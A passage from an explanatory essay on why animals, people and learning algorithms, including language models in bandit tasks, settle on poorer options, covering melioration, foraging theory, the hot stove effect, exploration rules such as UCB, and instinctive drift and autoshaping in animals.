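| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An animal that always chooses A, the option with the higher immediate payoff, earns 0.2 per choice, a third of what it would earn by always choosing the other option. Each choice of A gains 0.1 immediately but lowers each of the next ten payoffs by 0.05, a total loss of 0.5.

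Trying B once does not reveal the mistake. An animal that has been choosing only A gets 0.1 for its first choice of B, half of what it usually gets. The next three choices of B yield 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, so only the fourth yields more than the animal was getting before. On each of these four choices, A would have yielded 0.1 more than B.

### Pigeons and people in the trap

Vaughan tested pigeons in a procedure of this sort in 1981, and they spent more time on the key with the higher local rate of food even when this reduced their overall rate. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated the experiment and reversed the conditions several times. Most of the pigeons followed the changes in local rates, even when they got less food as a result. *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure* (Silberberg and Ziriax, 1985) offers a different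 explanation, that pigeons choose whatever is best at each moment instead of comparing rates over a longer period. Under both explanations, the pigeons neglected the later effects of their choices.

People make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by Herrnstein and colleagues, 17 people had ten minutes to earn two cents per key press. The wait for one key was always two seconds shorter than the wait for the other, but choosing the faster key lengthened the waits for both over the next ten choices. Nobody found the best strategy, which was to press only the slower key. All but one pressed the faster key more often, and over 40% of them pressed it at least nine times in ten.

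In 1993, Herrnstein and colleagues tested what makes the trap easier to escape. When the keys differed in waiting time, people gave almost 80% of their choices to the locally better one. When the keys differed in the value of the coin, displayed as a number, people gave it about 30%. They generally did worse when each choice affected payoffs for more of the choices that followed. Explicit instructions on how to earn the most helped only partly.

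One experiment was designed to separate impatience from misunderstanding as causes of poor choices. Taking the quicker coin slowed down the coins that followed. In one version people gained a cent for every coin that fell, so an impatient person would take the quicker coin and lose out later. In the other version they lost a cent for every coin, so the quicker coin was the right choice and impatience would have helped. People did slightly better when losing coins, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07), so impatience was probably a minor cause.

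Ordinary discounting is an even less likely explanation. In the example with A and B, choosing A maximises discounted reward only if γ is below about 0.67, which means each payoff counts for at least a third less than the one before. The choices in these experiments were seconds apart, and people collected their money at the end whichever key they pressed.

The better long-term option is also harder to recognise when payoffs depend on chance. *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) found that people chose the better long-term option when the payoffs varied in size but meliorated when they varied in probability. Unrewarded practice beforehand helped people overcome this. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006), 30 students each made 800 choices with payoffs that varied in probability. Every ten choices, two of the three groups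 saw how much they could expect to earn by carrying on as they were and how much by adopting the best strategy. Only six of the 30 students clearly favoured the better long-term option, and at least half of every group favoured the other option. Those who found the best strategy rarely abandoned it.

### Learning rules that lead to matching

Melioration describes what animals do but not how a brain produces it. In 2006 Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung showed mathematically that a broad class of learning rules for synapses, the connections between neurons, leads to matching. One such rule changes the strength W of a connection by

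ΔW = η(R − R̄)N

Here R is the reward, R̄ is its average, N is the activity of the neurons involved and η (eta) is the learning rate. Averaged over many choices, the change is proportional to the covariance of reward and neural activity. The covariance is positive if reward tends to be above average when the neurons are more active than usual.

Learning settles when the covariance is zero. If the neurons are more active for one choice than for the other, and the animal still chooses both options, the covariance is zero only when both yield the same average reward per choice, which is the condition for matching. Loewenstein and Seung's result therefore does not depend on the details of any one rule, so matching is weak evidence about which rule an animal uses.

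In the example with A and B, the covariance between reward and choosing A is x(1 − x) × 0.1. This is positive for any mixture, so the learner keeps strengthening A until it chooses only A. The rule fails because it credits each choice only with the reward that comes straight after it. REINFORCE would also count the later rewards. With little discounting, it would estimate the net effect of choosing A as 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and learn to choose B. But it would need many trials, because each later reward also depends on other choices.

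In their review *The misbehavior of reinforcement learning* (2014), Gianluigi Mongillo, Hanan Shteingart and Loewenstein compare value-based learning with methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour without storing values. Observing matching isn't enough to tell the two apart, because a learner that stores just one value for A and one for B will also drift towards A.

Li, McClure and colleagues (2006) found in *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game* that a simple learner with two stored values fitted human choices well in a similar game. A bar on a screen showed the reward, which depended on the current choice and the previous 20. In one version, the two options paid equally when people chose A about a third of the time, which was also the best mixture, and people settled near it. The experimenters then changed the payoffs without warning so that always choosing A became the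 best policy, although switching to it would lower income before raising it. People chose A more often for a while, then went back to about a third. Following immediate reward, which had been optimal in the first version, was now "grossly sub-optimal", in Li and colleagues' words.

### Seeing the whole state

A learner that stores one value for A and one for B treats every choice as if it were made in the same state. If its state included its last ten choices, temporal-difference learning could assign lower values to histories with many choices of A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, choosing A instead of B would gain 0.1 now and lose about 0.29 in discounted later reward. This learner would choose B if it had tried B for long enough to learn those values.

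Ten choices can form 1,024 sequences, however, and nobody tells the learner that ten is the right number or that only the count of A's affects the next payoff. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, asked whether even an ideal learner could work this out. Twelve students made 800 choices in the game that Neth and colleagues had used. Seven favoured the option that paid more immediately, and three favoured the one that paid more in the long run. The students earned an average of $7.72, while the best strategy would have earned about $10.67.

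Sims and colleagues then ran each student's choices and rewards through a statistical model that allowed for many possible rules linking past choices to payoffs. After 400 choices, about half of the students had seen misleading evidence that always choosing the better long-term option would pay the least. Melioration was a reasonable response to that evidence.

This defends the students' reasoning better than their behaviour. The model took each student's choices as given, and someone who rarely chooses the same option many times in a row gets little evidence of what a long run earns. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the students explored well, and that a model with different starting assumptions could reach different conclusions. They cite other experiments in which people maximised more often when the screen gave clues to the current state, which also suggests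 that not knowing the state is a large part of the problem. Impulsiveness may still contribute, since people recovering from drug addiction meliorated more than a control group.

### Impatience and natural choices

Animals are impatient in simpler tests too. A pigeon offered 2 pellets after 2 seconds or 4 pellets after 8 seconds may take the smaller reward, yet prefer the larger one if the experimenter adds 10 seconds to both waits. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes such reversals in animals, and in people choosing between sums of money weeks or years away.

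A constant discount factor can't explain a reversal, because adding ten seconds to both delays multiplies both values by γ¹⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it, because it divides each reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k sets the degree of impatience. With k at 1 per second, the smaller reward is worth more (0.67 against 0.44). With the extra ten seconds, the larger reward is worth more (0.21 against 0.15).

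The ecologist David Stephens has argued, partly from experiments with blue jays, that a short-sighted rule can work well in the situations where animals normally forage. Suppose the pigeon faces its choice repeatedly, with a 20-second pause after each reward. In the long run, the smaller reward yields 2 pellets every 22 seconds, or 0.09 a second, and the larger one yields 4 every 28 seconds, or 0.14 a second. A pigeon that ignores the pause compares 2 pellets in 2 seconds with 4 in 8, so it chooses the smaller reward and earns less over time.

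Suppose a wild bird finds 2 seeds in its first 2 seconds in a bush and would find 2 more if it stayed another 6 seconds. If it left for the next bush, 20 seconds away, it would take 22 seconds to get 2 more. The amounts and times are the same as in the laboratory, but here the bird can make the right choice just by comparing the next gain from each action. There might therefore have been little selection against the rule.

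### When to leave a patch

Few bushes offer such a simple choice, since food usually gets harder to find the longer a forager stays. The marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best time to leave. If g(T) is the food gained in T seconds in a patch, t is the travel time to the next one and all patches are alike, the long-run rate of gain is g(T)/(t + T). Ignoring energy costs, this is greatest when

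g′(T) = g(T)/(t + T)

The left side is the forager's current rate of finding food, and the right side is its average rate, including travel time. The forager should leave a patch as soon as its current rate falls to the average, so it should stay longer when patches are further apart.

Richard Cowie tested this in 1977 with great tits that searched for food in pots of sawdust. He lengthened the "travel" time between pots by fitting lids that were harder to remove, and the birds stayed longer at each pot, as the theorem predicts. The theorem is less reliable at predicting exactly how long animals stay. Peter Nonacs reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found that foragers usually stayed longer than predicted.

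An impatient animal will put off leaving a patch, even as the rate of food there falls, because leaving means travelling for a while with no food. In 2019 Gary Kane and colleagues found that rats overstayed, and that a form of discounting giving extra weight to immediate reward could explain both this and their impatience in a choice task. If so, Stephens's argument is incomplete, since it implies that short-sighted animals should do well in patches. Overstaying may have other causes, such as uncertainty about how good the next patch will be.

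### Artificial foragers

Machines make this mistake too. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained three programs to collect reward from two patches in a simulated world (*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The reward on a program's nth step in a patch was 30e^(−0.01n), so it fell by about 1% per step. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By the marginal value theorem, the best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

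DreamerV2, the model-based program, trained on sequences generated by its learned model. Its stays were close to the optimal length at all four distances, though it tended to stay slightly too long at three. PPO, a model-free program, stayed far too long. Its average stay was longest at the distance where the optimal stay was shortest, and it took indirect routes between patches. R2D2, the other model-free program, did not learn the task.

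Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient foraging comes from the ability to anticipate, not from reward maximisation alone, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They compared one model-based program with two model-free ones, all several years old and none tuned to the task. The programs also differed in ways other than the world model. DreamerV2 simulated only 15 steps ahead during training, less than the shortest optimal stay, so it must have relied on learned values for anything later.

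DreamerV2 overstays slightly, as animals do, but Fonseca and colleagues attribute this partly to the program's limited view of its surroundings and partly to randomness in its choice of actions, whereas Kane and colleagues proposed impatience as the cause in rats. The explanation for the students' melioration doesn't fit PPO's failure either. The students had to infer the effects of their past choices, but the patch darkened as its reward fell, so PPO's input showed how depleted it was.

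## Settling too early on one option

The pigeons and students who followed the better immediate reward went wrong because each choice changed the rewards available later. Even when choices don't affect later rewards, a learner can go wrong by stopping its tests of the alternatives too soon. Researchers study this mistake with bandit tasks, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The learner chooses repeatedly among options with fixed but unknown rewards, and after each choice it sees only the reward from the option it chose.

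Each choice earns a reward and also adds a little information. Taking the option that looks best so far is exploitation, and trying another to learn more about it is exploration. Researchers usually score a learner by its regret, the average reward it loses by not always choosing the best option:

regret = Σ (μ* − μₐ)

The sum runs over all the learner's choices. μ* (mu) is the average payoff of the best option, and μₐ is the average payoff of the option the learner took.

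### An unlucky start

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and option B gives the same reward with probability 0.6. A greedy learner tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives a reward on the first try and B does not, which leaves A's average at 1 and B's at 0. Later failures lower A's average but never to zero, so the learner never tries B again. Each later choice yields 0.1 less on average than B would, which adds up to 100 rewards over a thousand choices.

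A learner can also fail this way when neither option gives a reward at first, which happens in another fifth of runs. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps guessing until one option gives a reward, then stays with that option. That option is A about 45% of the time, so another 9% of runs fail.

More testing at the start helps, but slowly. A still has the higher average in about a quarter of runs after ten tries of each option, and in about 7% after a hundred tries of each. The learner cannot know in advance how many tries are enough, because that depends on the gap between the payoffs, which the tries are meant to measure.

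### Rules that keep exploring

The simplest remedy is to choose at random now and then. A learner that does this on one choice in ten will never abandon B for good. But half of its random choices go to A, so it keeps losing an average of 0.005 per choice, even after a million choices have left no doubt that B is better.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, directs exploration to the options the learner knows least about. It gives each option the score

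average payoff + c√(ln t / n)

and takes the option with the highest score. Here t is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried this option, and c sets how strongly it explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the option and grows slowly while the learner ignores it.

Suppose the learner has the same unlucky start, with c at 1, and A's next three results are a failure, a success and a failure. After five choices, A has an average of 0.5 from four tries and a score of 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13. B has an average of 0 from one try, but its score is 0 + 1.27 = 1.27, so the learner goes back to B. Even if A had succeeded every time, the learner would have gone back to B after ten choices.

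Because ln t grows without limit, the rule never drops an option permanently. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the standard result that UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices made, and that no rule can make regret grow more slowly in the long run. Going from a thousand choices to a million roughly doubles a regret that grows this way, but multiplies the regret of a learner stuck on A by a thousand.

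Over short periods, a greedy rule can earn as much as UCB. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, simulated tasks with five options. Both rules earned an average of 0.91 per choice over the first 50 choices, and UCB led by only 1.04 to 1.01 over 300. But the greedy rule was much riskier. In a quarter of its runs, it never chose the best option after the fiftieth choice, compared with 3% of UCB's runs.

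### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that ordinary learning can make people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, a tendency usually attributed to temperament. A learner that repeats whatever has worked gets no further evidence about options that began badly. The paper named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

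Suppose a bird can feed at two bushes. One always yields one worm. The other yields three worms or none with equal probability, an average of 1.5. The bird starts with the correct value of 1.5 for the risky bush and, after each visit, moves that value a fraction α of the way towards the result, where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5, one empty visit lowers the value to 0.75, and the bird switches permanently to the safe bush. Half of all such birds therefore leave after one visit. An observer who inferred their reward function from their choices would conclude that they dislike risk, although three worms are worth three times as much to them as one.

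With α at 0.3, an empty first visit lowers the value only to 1.05, which is still above 1, so the bird tries again. This agrees with Denrell and March's finding that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect. But a slow learner also takes longer to give up an option that really is bad, and a long enough run of empty visits will still drive it away from a good one.

The bias is towards undervaluing the risky bush. The bird corrects an overestimate when it visits the bush, but an underestimate keeps it away and so persists. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners that visit an unpromising option less often without giving it up completely. Their beliefs are also biased, because they collect less evidence about the options they underrate.

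### Learning traps

The hot stove effect depends on bad luck, but in *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied a trap that people fall into even when every outcome is perfectly predictable. Participants saw a series of items and chose whether to approach or avoid each one. Approaching an item brought a gain or a loss, depending on the item's features. Avoiding it brought no gain or loss, and gave participants no information about the item.

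Suppose items are blue or red, and square or round, in equal numbers. A person loses 1 by approaching a blue square and gains 1 by approaching anything else. Someone who approaches a blue square and loses may conclude that all blue items are bad. They then avoid blue circles too, so they never discover that those are rewarding. The rule seems to them to work perfectly, because every item they approach is rewarding. But it earns an average of 0.5 per item, the same as approaching everything, while the correct rule of avoiding only blue squares earns 0.75.

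In Rich and Gureckis's experiments, most people who saw an item's result only when they approached it came to rely on one of the two relevant features, while people who also saw what the avoided items would have given them used both. Rich and Gureckis attribute this trap to selective attention, which usually makes learning easier, and their computer simulations produced it too. Several changes to the task that should have helped people escape the trap did not.

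An exploration bonus would not necessarily help either. A learner that treats "blue" as a single option could sample it a thousand times and find that its average payoff is 0, the same as for avoiding it. To do better, the learner has to notice that the payoff depends on shape, just as the meliorating students needed to notice that their payoffs depended on their last ten choices.

### Children and foraging animals

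*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) turned this task into a game for young children. Yellow blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white. Some blocks, called "zaffs", set off a machine and won a reward, while trying any other block brought a loss. In one version, every block was a zaff except those with white stripes. Adults again settled on a rule with one feature. Children aged 4 to 7 tried more of the doubtful blocks, and more of them than of the adults learned the real rule.

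The children explored because they were more willing than adults to risk a loss, not because they failed to expect one. When Liquin and Gopnik asked for predictions, children and adults alike expected a block to cause a loss if it resembled one that had done so before. In a final study, the researchers gave children the kind of evidence that adults tend to collect, and gave adults the kind that children collect. Each group then learned much as the other normally does. This is good evidence that the adults' error came from the evidence they had chosen to collect, not from poorer reasoning about it.

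More exploration is not always better. Liquin and Gopnik describe bandit tasks in which one option always gives, say, three sweets and another always gives eight. Adults soon settle on the better option, but children as young as three go on choosing both. This is wasteful when payoffs are fixed, but it would be useful if they sometimes changed, and other studies suggest that children are more likely than adults to notice such changes. Even in the zaff game, children used what they had learned less efficiently than adults did.

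Animals also sample their options before settling on one. In 1978 John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits two feeding places with different, unknown chances of food. The birds tried both before concentrating on the better one, much as a model of optimal sampling predicted. Other apparent examples of exploration are harder to interpret. Herrnstein's pigeons kept visiting the poorer key, but food accumulated there while they were away, so the visits were worth making for the food alone. Tolman's rats learned the layout of a maze that contained no food, but a greedy learner that has found nothing anywhere has no preferred option and would wander too.

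Wild animals tend to exploit one patch and then travel a long way to another, according to *How generalization relates to the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2023). This strategy assumes that nearby places yield similar amounts of food. The assumption saves an animal from searching every square metre, but it may also lead the animal to give up wrongly on a whole hillside after finding one bare bush. The same kind of generalisation makes people avoid blue circles.

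### Language models that try too few options

Researchers run a bandit task on a language model by putting a record of past choices and rewards into the prompt and asking for the next choice. The model's weights don't change during the task, so it can learn only from that record.

With older models, a small change in the prompt's wording could determine whether they settled too early on one option. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early versions of Gemini. When told to get the most reward by pulling the best lever, the models often committed early to a poor one, but they explored more efficiently when told to find out which lever was best. With the second prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as standard exploration rules when the levers' payoff probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by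 0.2.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026, first released in April 2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Each model made 50 choices in each of 64 bandit tasks. With ten options and written reasoning before each answer, the smallest model tried 40% of the options and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new options after the tenth choice. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45%.

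The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy frequent choices. Schmied and colleagues gave the models records of random choices, with one option repeated up to 100 times at the end, and asked them for the next choice. The smallest model picked the most frequent option 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it usually picked the best option in the record instead of trying a new one.

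In one test, the researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model correctly identified the option with the highest score in 87% of its calculations. Yet in 58% of all choices it did so and then took the best option it had already tried, while in only 22% did it take the option it had correctly identified. Not knowing how to explore therefore doesn't fully explain why the model failed to do so.

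### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning and choices that earned more in bandit tasks. After 30,000 updates, the share of options the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points, despite falling during the first 10,000. When the record contained few repetitions, training reduced how often the model chose the most frequent option from 70% to 35%, but long runs of repetition still misled it.

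Giving models an extra reward of 1 for trying a new option during training raised the share of options they tried from 50% to 70%. Making a model try every option once at the start greatly improved its results. Once the models had some information about every option, they used it well, so most of their difficulty was in collecting it.

Chen and colleagues found a drawback to training small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks, although the training clearly raised average reward. They trained the models either by reinforcement learning or by showing them worked UCB calculations. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned an average of 0.79 per choice over 300 choices. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing as UCB would, it earned 1.05, slightly more than UCB itself.

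But the untrained model never abandoned the best option, while the trained model permanently abandoned it after the fiftieth choice in 7.8% of runs, compared with 3.1% for its teacher, UCB. These percentages come from 64 runs, so the difference is five runs against two, which could easily be chance.

The model's written reasoning is better evidence that it had become greedier. In 98% of its explanations it used a bonus of the form

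c√(ln(n + 1) / n)

which contains n, the number of times it had tried that option, but not t, the total number of choices. The bonus for a neglected option therefore never grows. Take the unlucky start once more, with c at 0.5 as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If A's average stays near 0.5, standard UCB goes back to B after about ten choices. In the model's version, B's score stays at 0.42 for ever, and the model never returns unless A's average falls a good deal. It also made frequent arithmetical mistakes, and when it departed from its own formula it usually took the greedy option.

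Chen and colleagues trace this to the training signal. Once UCB has learned which option is best, it mostly picks the greedy option too. In their simulations, it did so in 83% of its first 50 choices and 95% of all 300. A model rewarded for matching UCB can get most of the reward just by picking the greedy option, and the few choices where exploration matters have little influence on its training.

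### Order, names and early commitment

Later tests used larger models and found different kinds of rigidity. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two options, X and Y, that each gave a reward a quarter of the time. People in an earlier experiment had chosen each option about half the time. The models almost always began with X, and an early reward from X made them more likely to keep choosing it. When the randomness of their answers was set to its lowest level, they chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of runs.

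Sticking with one option didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the options were equally good. In a second task, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and at the same setting the models chose X at least 95% of the time. But they also tended to try X first, so the task couldn't show whether they would have switched to the better option after starting with the worse one. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, and reasoning had made a large difference to Gemma 2.

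Wang and colleagues fitted the choices with a Rescorla-Wagner rule and found low learning rates and almost no randomness in choice. The parameter for how consistently the models chose the higher-valued option reached the maximum the fit allowed. If a success counts as 1, a model with that setting would still choose an option worth 0.25 over one worth nothing only about 78% of the time. That is too seldom to explain such one-sided runs. The models may instead have tended to repeat their previous choices, as the habit component does in Collins's account of human choices.

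In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two partners, who answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The prompt included each partner's record and a note that a partner with few attempts might deserve another try. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to give nearly every question to the same partner, which in many runs was the worse one, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. The UCB algorithm gave most questions to the better partner but kept testing the other.

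Choi and colleagues then gave the Qwen model increasing help in choosing between two partners, who were right 60% and 40% of the time. Without help, it favoured the worse partner at the end of half its runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a separate program calculated the scores. Much of this model's difficulty was therefore in carrying out the calculation.

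The names of the options also affect how well models choose. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models three options with fixed payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. They scored regret from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. When the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to 0.79, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose only from 0.15 to 0.27. Because the payoffs never varied, trying each option once would have been enough to identify the best.

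Lowering all the payoffs by 100, to −25, −50 and −75, made the models explore much more and largely removed the influence of the names, although the differences between the options did not change. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect positive rewards, so they try other options when they get a negative one. Each condition was run only ten times, but the largest effects are too big to be due to chance.

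### The newest tests

The most recent test of this trade-off, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), has far more options. It simulates a laboratory that has 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates. Repeating a measurement shows whether a good result was luck, but uses up a chance to try something new. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the record of earlier orders and results in each prompt. The table gives the share of measurements that each model used for repeats and the true value of its final choice, first in an artificial search and then in one based on data from a real protein, GB1. The best candidate in each search has a true value of 8.76.

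| Searcher | Repeats, artificial | Final choice | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The fixed rule, which tries small changes to the best candidate so far, beat every model in the artificial search, but GPT-6.1 Sol did at least as well as the rule on GB1. The models made opposite mistakes. In the GB1 search, DeepSeek V3.1 tested only 2.4 different candidates on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often trusted a single lucky measurement.

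The models that repeated themselves most did so at least partly because most random candidates don't work, and they had trouble naming new ones that did. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, the models repeated themselves less, and two of them chose much better proteins on GB1. Giving them a running summary of their own results made little difference.

Other recent models can explore well when exploring doesn't reduce their reward. In *ExplorationBench* (2026), ten systems experimented with a small programming language whose manual was wrong, then solved new problems in it. Claude Opus 5 went from 3.8% to 89.0% correct in its best attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.0% to 88.1%. But results were erratic. Claude Opus 5 reached only 49.0% in its worst attempt, and in a fifth of all attempts a system finished at least three points below an earlier score. These systems had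 a limited budget but no reason to stop exploring and start collecting reward, so the test provides little evidence about greed.

No bandit test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 appears to have been published by early December 2026. These models may not commit to one option as early as GPT-5 did, since results vary so much between models and with reasoning and prompts.

### Whether the causes match

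A bird that avoids a bush, an adult who avoids blue circles and a model that always asks the same partner can all stay wrong because they never get the feedback that would correct them. Animals and machines do share this problem, whatever they are made of, which explains why supplying the missing feedback helps such different learners. Showing people the outcomes they had missed corrected their mistake, and making Gemma 2 try every option once greatly improved its choices.

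Missing feedback does not explain why the learner stopped looking. The adults in Liquin and Gopnik's study stopped mainly because they were unwilling to risk a loss they expected. For language models, several other explanations each have some experimental support. The smallest Gemma model copied whatever appeared most often in its prompt, even though the record included the payoffs of other options. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 formed a lasting preference based on the order of two letters. Chen and colleagues' models learned to choose greedily because greedy choices mostly satisfied the training reward, and some of Karim and Keon's models could no longer produce new ideas.

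Because of these differences, a remedy that works for one learner may not work for another. Denrell and March's argument implies that slower learning should make a learner more willing to return to an option that began badly, but Wang and colleagues' models already seemed to learn slowly and were still rigid. A calculator helped Qwen choose between partners, but it would not have helped the largest Gemma model in the many cases where the model did the sums correctly and then didn't act on the results.

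A direct test would be to show a model the reward from both options on every round, including the option it did not choose. If the model still stuck with the worse option, missing feedback could not be the reason.

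## Innate responses and rewards credited to the wrong cause

Missing feedback can't explain every persistent mistake, because some animals keep doing something that loses them food even though the loss follows directly each time and nothing stops them from doing otherwise. The best-known cases come from two animal trainers whose methods usually worked very well.

### Raccoons, pigs and chickens

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a business that had used operant conditioning to train over 6,000 animals of 38 species for fairs, museums and television. Some of the training failures followed a pattern.

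One raccoon had to put coins in a metal box to get food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned nothing and delayed the food, yet it got worse, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

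Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick at first, but over weeks or months the pigs began to drop the coins, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one pig did not earn enough food in a day. Making the animals hungrier strengthened the behaviour.

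In the wild, raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour tends to shift towards an animal's instinctive ways of getting food, and called this instinctive drift. Under the law of effect, dropping the coin in the box should have grown stronger and rubbing it should have died out.

These are trainers' reports of selected cases, with no control groups and few counts. One count suggests that drift is far from universal. About 20% of the chickens that had to peck plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor, as a chicken might break open a seed pod.

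### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins got better-controlled evidence from pigeons. They lit up a key for a few seconds before giving the birds grain, whether or not the birds pecked it. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping, because the birds in effect train themselves.

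Food followed those pecks, so it might have rewarded them by accident. In 1969 Williams and Williams ruled this out by making each peck turn off the light and cancel the food for that trial. A pigeon could get all the food by not pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds pecked less than in ordinary autoshaping but never stopped, and lost a good deal of food. Only one bird got more than 90% of the food. This result is known as negative automaintenance.

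Losing food did affect where the pigeons pecked. When Williams and Williams also lit a second key that the birds could peck without losing food, the birds mostly pecked that one. When the two keys swapped roles, the birds soon switched. They could learn to peck a different key much more easily than they could learn to stop pecking.

Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that pigeons' first pecks at a key were brief, regardless of how the experimenters had trained the birds. Rewarding or not rewarding brief pecks did not change how often they occurred, but longer pecks did respond to reward. They proposed that the brief pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behaviour and that food produces them directly.

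However, pigeons mostly learned not to peck in a 2006 experiment by Federico Sanabria and colleagues, who used a slightly different procedure in which the light stayed on after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two groups of birds may have differed in how strongly the light attracted them. Their model can reproduce both results, but only because they chose a different strength of attraction for each, so it shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't confirm it.

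### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, starting a few days after they hatched, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 centimetres towards it widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and walking 10 centimetres away narrowed the gap by the same amount. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it but had to walk further than if it had stayed still.

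Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. Hershberger ran two versions of each condition. In the first, all the visible surroundings moved with the cup, and in the second, only the cup moved. Chicks that could walk towards the cup reached it on 94% of trials in the first version and 99% in the second. Chicks that had to walk away from it succeeded on 22% and 35%, and typically chased the cup down the runway repeatedly. They did as well as the others once Hershberger turned off the tracking device.

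When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away improved at first and then got worse, rather like the Brelands' pigs. They had learned to walk to shiny tape marking where they would meet the cup, but they began turning towards the food too soon and drove it away. One chick in the other version succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its head up, apparently watching the tape above the cup instead of the cup.

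Hershberger thought that a chick chooses what to get closer to, and its legs then automatically move to reduce the remaining distance. In the reversed runway, each of these movements increased the distance. He blamed this, rather than a conflict between instinct and learning, for the chicks' failure. The experiment doesn't distinguish his explanation from an irresistible urge to approach food, since both predict that the chick will run after the cup.

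### How approach can win

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) offers one explanation for all these failures. An animal learns both how good each of its actions has proved and how much reward to expect in a situation. In standard reinforcement learning, that expectation affects behaviour only by helping the animal learn which actions are good. Dayan and colleagues propose that expecting reward also triggers approach directly, regardless of how much reward approaching has brought.

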